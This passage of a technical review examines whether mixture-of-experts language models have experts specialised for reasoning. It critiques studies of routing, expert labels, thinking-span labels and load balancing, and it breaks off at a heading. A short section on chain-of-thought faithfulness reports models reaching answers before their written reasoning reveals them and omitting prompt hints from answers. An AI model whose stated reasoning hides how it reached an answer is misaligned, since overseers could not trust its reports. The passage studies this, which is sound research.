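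These figures depend heavily on the choice of the last token. Prompts for multiple-choice questions usually end the same way whatever the subject, for instance with "Answer:". If these prompts did too, the study has the same weakness as counting opening markers at a fixed place in a template. The size of the shares also suggests a common ending. Training spreads the load among experts across all tokens, so five of 128 experts could hardly take two-thirds of the weight everywhere, but they easily could at one recurring position.

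Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages, which have no exam format. Small committees appeared again, which they take as a sign that the phenomenon is general, but the members were mostly different. In the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, the two committees share one expert in eight layers and none in the other six. This means that only 8 of the 32 exam committee members in those layers are also members for web text. Chance would produce only about one, so a few experts do seem to be widely used.

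Committee membership also depends on the number of experts used per token. When OLMoE ran with six experts per token instead of its usual eight, only 39% of the original committee members remained. With 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did.

The evidence linking the committee to reasoning is a chart of which words activate which members. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, "Which", "What", "Suppose" and question marks repeatedly activated the same members across at least three domains. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the committee acts as a "reasoning controller". But "the", "a" and "in" also activated overlapping members, and for these words they describe a syntactic backbone.

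Common syntax is the simpler explanation for both groups of words. The committee consists of experts that are active in every domain, and all of these words occur in every domain. Exam questions often begin with "Which" or "What", and many mathematics problems begin with "Suppose". Those words are also part of the question, so the model processes them before it starts reasoning. An expert that controls reasoning should respond more to "Suppose we double both sides" than to "I suppose so", and should also respond to an inference that contains none of these words. The chart cannot test either prediction because it shows only whether a word reliably activates an expert.

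One experiment does go beyond observation. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee's weights in one layer at a time, rescaled the remaining weights and ran the exam again:

| Layer masked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The committee clearly matters to the output, but the damage looks much broader than a loss of reasoning. Guessing on a four-option exam gets about 25% right, while the masked model got only 19%, 14% and 5% of the questions it answered right. It may have lost the ability to answer in the required form. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically mask random or equally active experts for comparison, so the result cannot show whether the committee contains causal "driver" experts or whether removing any heavily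 weighted experts would do the same damage.

### A thinking model and its non-thinking twin

Alibaba released Qwen3-30B in a Thinking version, which writes out its working, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both have the same architecture, so comparing them might show how learning to think changes the use of experts. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded the routing of every token the two models generated on nine sets of problems, and calculated two relevant scores.

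The first, routing specialisation, is the average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between a layer's use of its experts and even use. It is 0 if all experts run equally often. With natural logarithms, a layer that used half its experts equally and never used the rest would score 0.69. The second, domain isolation, is 1 minus the average similarity between one domain's pattern of expert use and those of the other domains. It is 0 if all domains use the experts in the same proportions and 1 if they have no experts in common.

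| Problems | Specialisation, Instruct | Specialisation, Thinking | Isolation, Instruct | Isolation, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Science | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Medicine, first set | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Medicine, second set | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| General knowledge | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Code, first set | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
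| Code, second set | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Law | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Finance | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The Thinking version used its experts more unevenly in eight of the nine sets. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that complex reasoning needs "precise routing to specific expert subsets". They say less about the isolation scores, which fell in seven of the nine sets. Together, these changes mean the Thinking version concentrates on fewer experts, and these experts are more similar across subjects.

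Either a set of general reasoning experts or a shared writing style would produce this pattern. Thinking text about law and thinking text about code both contain a lot of first-person English, such as "Okay, let me check", whereas a direct answer about law looks very different from a program.

The 1,024-token limit on each output makes the second explanation more plausible, because reasoning models often need several thousand tokens for a hard problem. Many of the Thinking model's outputs probably stopped before it had finished reasoning, so the comparison is largely between the start of its reasoning and a direct answer. Feeding identical text to both models would separate the effect of the training from the effect of the text.

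The same study found that DeepSeek-R1 (the later R1-0528 version) used its experts far more evenly than the Qwen models did. Its specialisation scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.31, compared with 0.49 to 0.99 for Qwen3-235B's Thinking version, and its isolation scores were lower in every set. DeepSeek-R1 therefore shares more experts between subjects.

### How much a selected expert contributes

Selection is an incomplete sign of activity. An expert can be selected for a token and return a vector close to zero, in which case it has used computing power and changed almost nothing. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, therefore measure an expert's contribution, which is its routing weight multiplied by the length (norm) of its output:

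$$\text{contribution}_e = w_e \cdot \lVert \text{Expert}_e(h) \rVert$$

In the earlier example of a four-expert layer, A had a weight of 0.6 and an output of (10, 0), and B had a weight of 0.4 and an output of (0, 5). Multiplying each weight by the length of the output gives a contribution of 6 for A and 2 for B. A's contribution is three times as large as B's, but the routing weights alone would make A look only 1.5 times as important.

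This measure is limited because it captures the length of an expert's contribution but not its direction. Two experts can make large contributions that cancel each other out, and a large change has little effect on the answer if later layers don't use it.

Herbst and colleagues used the measure to describe all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, roughly a thousand in total. They ran the models on two million tokens of web pages, code, papers and other text, split into 32-token snippets. For each expert, they took the 40 snippets in which its contribution peaked highest. They then gave 20 of these to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, along with the next words that the expert's output favoured, and had it write a one-sentence label.

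To check a label, the same Gemini model received ten more of the expert's snippets mixed with ten from other experts in the layer, and picked out the ones that fit the label. The F1 score is 1 if the model picks all of the expert's snippets and no others. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the experts push the output in the direction their labels predict. Gemini used the labels to write sentences with a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers tested ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 sentences per expert, and ranked the experts in the layer by how much each raised the target word's score.

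In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it went unselected in 80% of cases. Ranking first is much better evidence than ranking in the top eight. OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per layer, so an expert in the top eight may have done no more than get selected. The test calculates each expert's direct effect from a normal run and leaves out effects that pass through later layers. Herbst and colleagues describe it as capturing "true causal mechanics", but they did not remove any expert to see whether the prediction changed.

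### Narrow operations and the labels nearest to reasoning

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than specialists in broad subjects or single tokens. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in mathematical typesetting code, another completes chemical names, and a third predicts the rules and statistics of role-playing games. A Qwen3 expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

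To back up the labels, they grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related words and measured how far each expert's favoured words departed from its layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the bracket expert, the departure was 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. Experts in the later layers generally looked far more specialised with fine clusters than with coarse ones. Some of this rise is mathematically inevitable, because splitting clusters into smaller ones can reveal differences between two distributions but cannot hide them. The steepness of the rise is still informative, and the individual examples are convincing.

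Several experts have labels that come close to describing reasoning. Expert 23 in OLMoE's layer 9 handles "contrastive and concessive conjunctions or adverbs marking shifts in reasoning or sequence". Two others in the same layer respond to logical connectives and to words that introduce hypothetical, conditional or explanatory clauses. An expert in layer 4 responds to evidence, factual claims and justifications for conclusions.

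The label of expert 23 would fit "alternatively" well, but it would also fit "however" in an encyclopedia article about cheese. If DeepSeek-R1 has an expert like this, it would probably run whenever the model changes its approach. A researcher who looked only at reasoning traces could conclude that the expert causes the change, when it may only process the word that marks it.

The method also favours narrow descriptions. The labelling model is given only an expert's highest peaks, which may not represent what the expert usually does, and must produce a single hypothesis of 3 to 12 words. When an expert does something broad, the label may describe an incidental detail instead. For example, the label for expert 76 in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B mentioned philosophical, legal and logical propositions, because several snippets named things like Murphy's Law or Socrates. The label scored only 0.30.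 Herbst and colleagues read the snippets themselves and found that the expert runs on general truths, hypothetical cases and causal explanations in any subject, from technical advice to business.

### Where the studies disagree about a general reasoning expert

All four studies are consistent with the view that routing depends on context as well as on the token, and that some experts are useful in many subjects. None found an expert that is active almost only during reasoning. They disagree about what the widely used experts do. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a small core that controls reasoning and syntax in every subject. Olson and colleagues describe different experts for different reasoning processes, and Herbst and colleagues describe hundreds of narrow operations, few of them related to reasoning.

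The conflict comes partly from using different measures. The standing committee consists of experts with a high *average* weight at the last token of a question, while the labels describe the *peaks* of an expert's contribution in general text, so one expert could belong to a committee and also have a narrow label.

The two studies overlap enough to check this for OLMoE. The committee tables number its 16 layers from 1. Herbst and colleagues probably number them from 0, as software usually does, so the committee's layers 8 and 10 would be their layers 7 and 9. If both teams also used the same release of the model, the labels of the four committee members in those layers are:

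| Committee layer | Expert | What its label describes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | Line breaks and separators in lists, headers and product descriptions |
| 8 | 45 | Line breaks and standard punctuation in code comments and headers |
| 10 | 8 | Punctuation after abbreviations, technical identifiers or web addresses |
| 10 | 12 | Separators such as line breaks, quotation marks and parts of web addresses |

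These are the experts you would expect at the end of a formatted exam question. The labels for the committee members in layers 2 and 5 describe parts of names, word endings and contracted negatives such as "don't". If the two numberings match after all, the labels for layers 1, 4, 7 and 9 describe word fragments, kinds of noun and promotional text. None of the labels is about reasoning in either case, so formatting and syntax explain these committees better than control of reasoning does.

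The best candidate for a general reasoning expert in these studies is expert 76 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates on hypothetical cases and causal explanations. It is not in the standing committee for its layer, whether that layer is numbered 24 or 25. The evidence for it is a few dozen snippets of ordinary text, none from a model's reasoning traces. Its output favoured Chinese words almost exclusively, which Herbst and colleagues link to the large amount of Chinese text that Qwen3 probably saw in training. If expert 76 also ranks high in several of the lists that Wang, Fayyaz and Peng made for the same model's reasoning steps, it would be worth removing it to see what the model can no longer do.

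## Whether thinking text is a good label for reasoning

To look for reasoning experts, a researcher first has to label which tokens are reasoning. The easiest way is to count every token in the thinking span as reasoning and every other token as something else. The marker score similarly assumes that reasoning starts at the opening marker. The thinking-span label can be wrong, since a model may reason outside the span and much of what it writes inside may not be reasoning.

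### Reasoning outside the span

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reasoning model does when it can't use its thinking span. The main model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Normally it wrote its thinking and then a solution. In the NoThinking set-up, the span already contained the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and the model continued from there.

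They compared NoThinking with thinking on seven sets of problems in mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving. On the two theorem-proving sets, NoThinking did as well as thinking with 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five, it generally solved fewer problems with a single attempt, but it caught up when they allowed many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

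NoThinking did better when both set-ups had a small token budget. With 700 tokens per problem on the 2023 American Mathematics Competition, it got 51.3% right, against 28.9% for thinking. The limit explains part of this gap. When the budget ran out, the software ended the thinking and forced an answer, so many of those answers probably came from unfinished work. With about 3,500 tokens, thinking was ahead again on single attempts.

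Ma, He and colleagues question whether thinking is necessary, but their NoThinking method removed only the text in the thinking span, and the model still wrote a step-by-step solution after it. On the programming problems, NoThinking hardly shortened the output, so the model may have done much the same work after the span. A search that relied on the thinking label would count all of these solutions as text without reasoning.

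Qwen3 also does some reasoning when its thinking is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared both modes of Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that answers directly, and counted reflective words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in all the answers.

| Problems | Measure | Qwen3, thinking on | Qwen3, thinking off | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
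| MATH500 | Correct | 93% | 83% | 60% |
| | Tokens per answer | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| | Reflective words | 83,703 | 646 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Correct | 63% | 24% | 7% |
| | Tokens per answer | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| | Reflective words | 12,184 | 184 | 0 |
| GPQA | Correct | 59% | 48% | 30% |
| | Tokens per answer | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 |
| | Reflective words | 66,152 | 616 | 0 |

With thinking off, Qwen3 wrote more than the older model and sometimes reconsidered its work in the visible answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes this mode as "a softened form of thinking". A judge model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers that three sizes of Qwen3 gave in this mode. These high rates are unsurprising because the problems call for a worked solution.

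The amount of leakage depends on training. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of thinking and direct answers. On MATH500, it used 64,622 reflective words with thinking off and 105,655 with thinking on. The same base model used none when they trained it only on direct answers. The label can therefore range from fairly clean to nearly useless, depending on the model.

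Models can also resume thinking when prompted to skip it, according to experiments described in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Some models wrote a second closing marker, which a researcher can detect, but others did not.

In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) found a similar overlap in the hidden states of three small models that can either think or answer directly. At one layer, they subtracted the average hidden state in direct-answer mode from the average in thinking mode to get a direction towards thinking. They then trained the models with thinking switched off. The versions that improved most had also moved furthest in this direction.

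Pushing the hidden states of the original models the same way, to test whether the shift mattered, closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between direct answering and thinking on 120 competition problems. Reversing the shift in nine trained versions removed 54.5% of their gains on average, while pushing in a random direction changed almost nothing. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports further support from interventions on weights and attention heads.

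None of Liu and Honavar's models uses a mixture of experts. But a router takes the hidden state as input, so an expert that responds to this shift could also be active outside the thinking span.

### What else the span contains

Some thinking text adds little. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports that thinking helps notably only on challenging problems. *SLAT* (2026) gives two examples of padding. In one, the model keeps restating the problem and its constraints. In the other, it reaches the right answer, then adds a long explanation and a mock Python program to check it.

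*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured repetition by cutting the thinking into equal segments and comparing each with the most similar earlier one. Similarity rose as the thinking went on. Some of that rise comes from the method, because later segments have more earlier segments to match.

Finer labels divide the thinking span into different kinds of text. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) sorts sentences into eight kinds, including reading, planning, exploring and verifying. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng use six categories, defining restatement as text without new inference and "execution" as deriving a new result.

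The experts chosen for each behaviour scored 77% on average at identifying it in a new set of problems, where chance is 50%. The score was 86% for reflection, 81% for conclusions and 75% for restatement, but only 63% for execution, the behaviour closest to actual inference. Counting activations over the whole thinking span mixes these behaviours, so the top experts could easily be those for reflection or restatement.

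### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Text that reads like reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped the thinking at many points on multiple-choice questions and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

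- A small classifier, called a probe, read the hidden states up to that point.
- The researchers forced the model to answer immediately.
- Another language model read the thinking so far and judged whether it had settled on an answer.

If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model already has an answer that its text doesn't reveal. This happened on MMLU, where most questions test recall. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, DeepSeek-R1's text revealed the answer at about the same pace as its hidden states did.

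Boppana and colleagues measured this as the difference between how fast the probe and the reading model improved as the thinking continued. A value of 0 means they improved at the same pace. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227.

Ending the thinking as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. So on easy questions, most thinking tokens may come after the model could have answered. An expert active on those tokens may help write an explanation rather than find the answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues used AIME and GPQA Diamond problems to select their experts, so this is less of a concern for those experts.

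Text that comes after an early answer can still be useful, since it may check the answer or make it more certain. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested this directly by giving models between 0% and 90% of their own reasoning and calculating the probability of the answer they had eventually given. In nearly all the models and training runs, this probability rose as the models were given more of the reasoning.

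Another test of faithfulness adds a hint to the prompt. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) examines, the prompt begins with a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option but its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the usual test counts the reasoning as unfaithful. The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out the hint.

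The results also depend on which classifier is used. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier labeled 69.7% of reasoning as faithful and another labeled 82.6%. The same study found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers, so thinking text can contain relevant information that the answer leaves out.

Hint tests matter less than truncation tests for finding experts. The label only requires that computation on thinking tokens contributes to the answer, and a model that doesn't mention a hint can still use the rest of its written reasoning.

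### Vocabulary and style

Thinking text comes before the answer, is often in the first person and has its own vocabulary. In the Qwen3 results above, reflective words appeared roughly 20 to 28 times as often per token with thinking on as with thinking off, on the same problems.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes using sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into features. It used a separate autoencoder for each mode, on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The strongest thinking feature responded to calculations and to phrases such as "Wait, let's see", while the strongest NoThinking feature responded to the code for typesetting mathematics.

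On easy problems, reasoning words such as "therefore" and "first" made up 6.1% of the tokens that activated the main thinking features and 2.9% of those that activated the main NoThinking features. On medium problems the figures were almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.3%. Each autoencoder has its own list of features, so the comparison can't show whether a feature from one mode is also active in the other.

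Cheng and colleagues also suppressed each of the three most active thinking features while the model was thinking. The model then almost never put its final answer in the required box, and its output became at least twice as long and more repetitive. They conclude that reasoning and formatting share features. But suppressing any very active feature might disrupt the text, and the results for these three can't rule that out. Either way, a lower score on a mathematics test after suppressing a feature would be weak evidence that the feature was used for reasoning.

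### Putting cue words into ordinary text

If a component responds to reasoning, adding the word "wait" to a news article shouldn't activate it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested autoencoder features in this way:

1. They selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text.
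2. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly.
3. They inserted a few of these into ordinary passages and measured how much the activation increased.

Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning texts, the insertions activated between 45% and 90% of the features, including features that showed only a small effect. In the 14 main combinations, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect. In one of the models, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the insertions activated 59% or 77% of the features, depending on the reasoning texts.

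The researchers then tested 248 of the features that had not responded. For each feature, Gemini 3 Pro wrote ordinary texts designed to activate it, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated it. None of the features passed the test.

This test is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and could stop after three of each kind, so a feature with a real but imperfect link to reasoning could fail. The selection also favoured features that respond to single words, because it used each feature's highest activation anywhere in a 64-token passage. Ma, Liang and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, which their tests of individual features would miss.

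### What carries over to experts

Thinking text differs from other text in style, so any method that selects model components by comparing the two can select for style instead of reasoning. If "wait" is much more common in thinking text, an expert that responds to "wait" will score highly whether or not it contributes to reasoning.

The percentages for autoencoder features don't carry over to experts. Ma, Liang and colleagues show mathematically, in a simplified model, that an autoencoder's limit on active features favours a constant cue over reasoning that varies from text to text. Routers have a different training objective. An expert is also a whole network that can do different things on different tokens, so one that responds to "wait" may still contribute to the inference that follows.

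The closest evidence on experts comes from Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, who trained simple classifiers to recognise their six behaviours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers reached 0.709 using router scores, 0.624 using the model's initial representation of each token, 0.566 using word counts, and 0.124 using only the position in the trace. Routing therefore contains information about the kind of step beyond the words, although the words alone are fairly predictive. This test compares steps within the thinking span, so it doesn't show how routing differs between thinking and other text.

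### The case for using the label anyway

Supporters of the thinking label can reply that it is easy to apply and unambiguous, and that researchers can still find something real with a label that contains many errors. Liu and Honavar found their direction just by comparing the two modes, and moving along it changed how many problems the models solved.

Reflective words may also be better signs of reasoning than their critics suggest. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in answers where the probe's prediction changed a lot, but their results were inconsistent on whether they occurred at the same point in the text as those changes.

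Suppose an expert runs on a share *r* of reasoning tokens and a share *s* of other tokens. If a share *p* of the thinking span and a share *q* of the answer is really reasoning, the difference in the expert's activity between the two is:

$$\text{difference} = (p - q)(r - s)$$

Suppose an expert runs on 12% of reasoning tokens and 2% of other tokens. If 70% of the thinking text and 30% of the answer is reasoning, the expert's activation rate is 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points higher on thinking tokens than on answer tokens. With perfect labels, the difference would be 10 points. The labeling errors weaken the signal but don't reverse it, and they wouldn't change the ranking of experts if activation depended only on whether a token was reasoning.

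The thinking and the answer also differ in style. Suppose another expert runs on 12% of chatty first-person tokens and 2% of others, and such tokens make up 60% of the thinking but only 5% of the answer. Its activation rate is then 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 points higher on the thinking than on the answer, so it ranks above the reasoning expert. More data would make the estimated difference more precise but would not correct the ranking.

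Liu and Honavar's direction also seems to mix the two. At the best setting, it brought reflective words to 89–97% of their normal level in thinking mode but closed only about 70% of the accuracy gap.

### Controls that separate reasoning from style

Telling these experts apart requires texts in which reasoning, style and markers don't all occur together. The table shows what three idealised experts would do.

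| Text | Reasoning expert | Thinking-style expert | Opening-marker expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem solved with thinking on | Active | Active | Active at the marker |
| The same problem with thinking off and a worked solution in the answer | Active | Mostly inactive | Active at the marker if the template adds one |
| Chatty text without reasoning, inside the markers | Inactive | Active | Active at the marker |
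| A proof in plain prose, without markers | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Ordinary text with "wait" and "therefore" inserted | Inactive | Active at those words | Inactive |

Having a model solve the same problem with thinking on and off keeps the subject constant, but the model may still reason in its answers when thinking is off. Researchers need to check whether those answers contain worked solutions. If they do, a reasoning expert should stay active, and a researcher who expected it to become inactive would wrongly reject it.

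The sentence that Ma, He and colleagues put in the thinking span is a small example of text without reasoning inside the markers. A longer example could be a first-person account of a walk, full of "hmm" and "okay". A textbook proof could serve as reasoning outside the markers. An even better test would place the same proof inside the span in one run and after it in another, so that any change in routing would have to come from the markers or the surrounding text. The model doesn't need to write anything in these tests, because a researcher can supply the text and record the routing as the model reads it.

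A researcher could also shuffle the labels, tossing a coin for each problem to decide whether to swap "thinking" and "answer", then ranking the experts again. Repeating this many times shows how often an expert would reach the observed score without any consistent link to thinking. Swapping whole passages is stricter than shuffling individual tokens, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent evidence. But an expert for chatty English would pass this test as easily as one for reasoning, since style and reasoning both follow the true label, so only the changed texts can separate the two.

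## What determines which experts the router selects

A router selects experts using only the hidden state. It can select an expert more often during reasoning only if reasoning changes the hidden state, and it will also select that expert more often when something else changes the hidden state in the same way. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that experts seem to specialise because related texts have similar hidden states, and that these similarities need not match any category a person would recognise.

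### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Because the router is linear, the difference between two tokens' scores is the router's matrix times the difference between their hidden states. If the hidden states are close, the scores must be close too. Proposition 1 in the paper puts a limit on the difference:

$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j \rVert \le \lVert P\Pi_r \rVert \cdot \lVert \Pi_r(h_i - h_j) \rVert + \lVert P(I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

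Here *P* is the router matrix, *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the hidden states of two tokens, *I* is the identity matrix, and Π with subscript *r* keeps only the *r* directions in which hidden states vary most. In words, the gap between the two sets of scores is at most a constant times the gap between the hidden states along those main directions, plus a remainder. The constant is the most by which the router can stretch a difference along the main directions. The proof splits the difference between the hidden states into a part along the main directions and a part outside them, then uses the fact that the length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths.

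In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the part outside the main directions was close to zero when *r* was 1,200. But the actual score differences were far below the proposition's limit, so how closely scores follow hidden states in practice has to be measured.

The study compared all pairs of tokens from 16 passages of web text at the middle layer of five models. Plotting the distance between hidden states against the distance between router scores produced a rough triangle. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, while pairs with very different hidden states had scores that ranged from similar to very different.

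Among 100 passages of web text and 100 of mathematics, those with more similar average hidden states also used more similar experts. Two passages from the same source usually had more similar hidden states than a web passage and a mathematics passage did. This difference would be enough to make some experts look like mathematics experts.

### Different hidden states can share experts

The converse of the proposition is false. For example, suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D. The router gives them scores of *x*, *y*, −*x* and −*y*, respectively, and selects the two experts with the highest scores.

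| Token | Hidden state | A | B | C | D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | 10 | 1 | −10 | −1 | A and B |
| 2 | (1, 10) | 1 | 10 | −1 | −10 | A and B |
| 3 | (10, −1) | 10 | −1 | −10 | 1 | A and D |

Tokens 1 and 2 are 12.7 apart but share both experts, while tokens 1 and 3 are only 2 apart and share just one. The proposition still holds for tokens 1 and 3 because their scores differ little, but a small difference is enough to change which expert ranks second.

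Most of the hidden state also has no effect on which experts a real router selects. A router with 128 experts computes 128 scores, so if the hidden state has 2,048 dimensions, at least 1,920 independent directions have no effect on the scores. Two tokens' hidden states could differ greatly along these directions and the router would still select the same experts.

Similar hidden states are roughly sufficient for similar scores, but the paper's triangular plots show that they are not necessary. The abstract therefore overstates the relationship when it calls them "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use.

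In the appendix's experiment, keeping only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048 left the highest-scoring expert unchanged for nearly all tokens, but changed the sixth-place expert for more than 40% of them. Some of these changes may be swaps between neighbouring ranks. Still, selection frequency counts a narrow sixth place as much as a clear first place, so it gives a lot of weight to choices that depend on small details of the hidden state.

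The part of the space in which the router selects an expert can also contain unrelated things. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted each expert's selection in gpt-oss-20b and grouped them by meaning. Each expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with about 17 for random features. An expert that runs on expressions of doubt may therefore also run on several unrelated things.

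### How load balancing affects the router

Hidden states often have a large component in common. If that component favoured one expert, the router would select that expert for nearly every token, which load balancing is meant to prevent. Proposition 2 describes the result in a simplified setting, where each hidden state is a shared part μ plus a part that differs from token to token:

$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

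The balancing loss is smallest when the experts' average routing probabilities are equal. The authors show that a router that comes close to this minimum must give every expert nearly the same score for the shared part:

$$P\mu \approx c\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a list of ones and *c* is a single number. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the ranking nor the routing weights (when a softmax produces them), so the shared part no longer affects the choice of experts.

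For example, suppose the shared part of the hidden state adds 5 points to expert A's score and 1 point to expert B's, while the rest changes each score by at most 1 point. The router then always picks A over B. If training changes the router so that the shared part adds 3 points to both scores, the choice depends on the rest of the hidden state, which varies between tokens.

The proof assumes that scores are small and that training adjusts the router only for balance. Real training also rewards good predictions, so the paper predicts that a router will give shared directions less weight rather than ignore them completely.

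What counts as shared depends on the text over which the loss is calculated. In a small batch that contains only mathematics, the subject is shared, so the loss trains the router not to select experts by subject. Lasy and colleagues make a similar argument about small batches. By the same logic, applying this loss during a training stage in which almost all the text was thinking would discourage the router from reserving experts for thinking.

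The evidence from finished models fits the theory but has a confounder. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with an auxiliary loss, the hidden states within a passage become more alike in deeper layers, but the expert choices after layer 11 do not become more alike to the same extent. The router responds only weakly to the direction the hidden states share. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found no such suppression in Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which have no auxiliary loss. But their developers also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), and in Trinity Mini the hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so the router had less to suppress.

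Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trained two models with a billion parameters from the same starting point and changed only the balancing rule. They measured the average similarity between different experts' router rows at three layers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. It was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the auxiliary loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with biases. A component that all the rows share adds the same amount to every score, so a shared component is one way for a router to meet the condition in Proposition 2.

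DeepSeek-R1 relies mainly on biases, which can have a similar effect on the ranking. If a shared direction raises one expert's score on every token, that expert becomes overloaded and its bias falls until the advantage is gone. The router in *Beyond Magnitude* (Xiros, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) deals with shared structure more directly by scoring each token on how it differs from a running average of hidden states. Its boundaries between experts matched linguistic structure more closely than those of a standard router.

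### The same token in different contexts

The hidden state depends on both the token and its context, so gpt-oss-20b routes "apple" differently in code than in everyday text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that routing in deeper layers differed when the same six-token sentence appeared in an everyday context and a medical one.

Routing at marker tokens also varies with the problem and the reasoning effort. In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) had mixture-of-experts models solve each problem 64 times and compared the routing at a fixed token. They used the routing from the step that predicted the token, so the token itself could not have influenced it. For ten problems from a mathematics competition, they compared a Qwen model's routing at the token that ends its turn. Less than 5% of the nearest neighbours (the answers with the most similar routing)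 came from a different problem. In gpt-oss, routing at the marker before the final response differed between low, medium and high reasoning effort, and less than 1% of the nearest neighbours came from another level.

These markers come after the reasoning, whereas the opening thinking marker comes before it. The router can therefore select different experts for the same closing marker from one problem to the next. Some of the difference may depend on what the model has just worked out, but it could also depend on the problem's vocabulary or the length of the answer. The comparison does not separate these effects.

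Chen and colleagues also found that answers with similar routing tended to agree. They measured routing over 16 tokens, starting at the marker that opens the final answer. Agreement between attempts with similar routing, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.86 for GPQA, 0.59 for one mathematics competition and 0.54 for AIME 2025. The 16 tokens can include the answer itself, which for GPQA is a single letter, so part of the effect is probably the router responding to the answer's text. Routing at the marker alone also predicted agreement, but less well. Neither measure shows whether an answer is correct, because many attempts can reach the same wrong answer.

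### Solutions to the same problem

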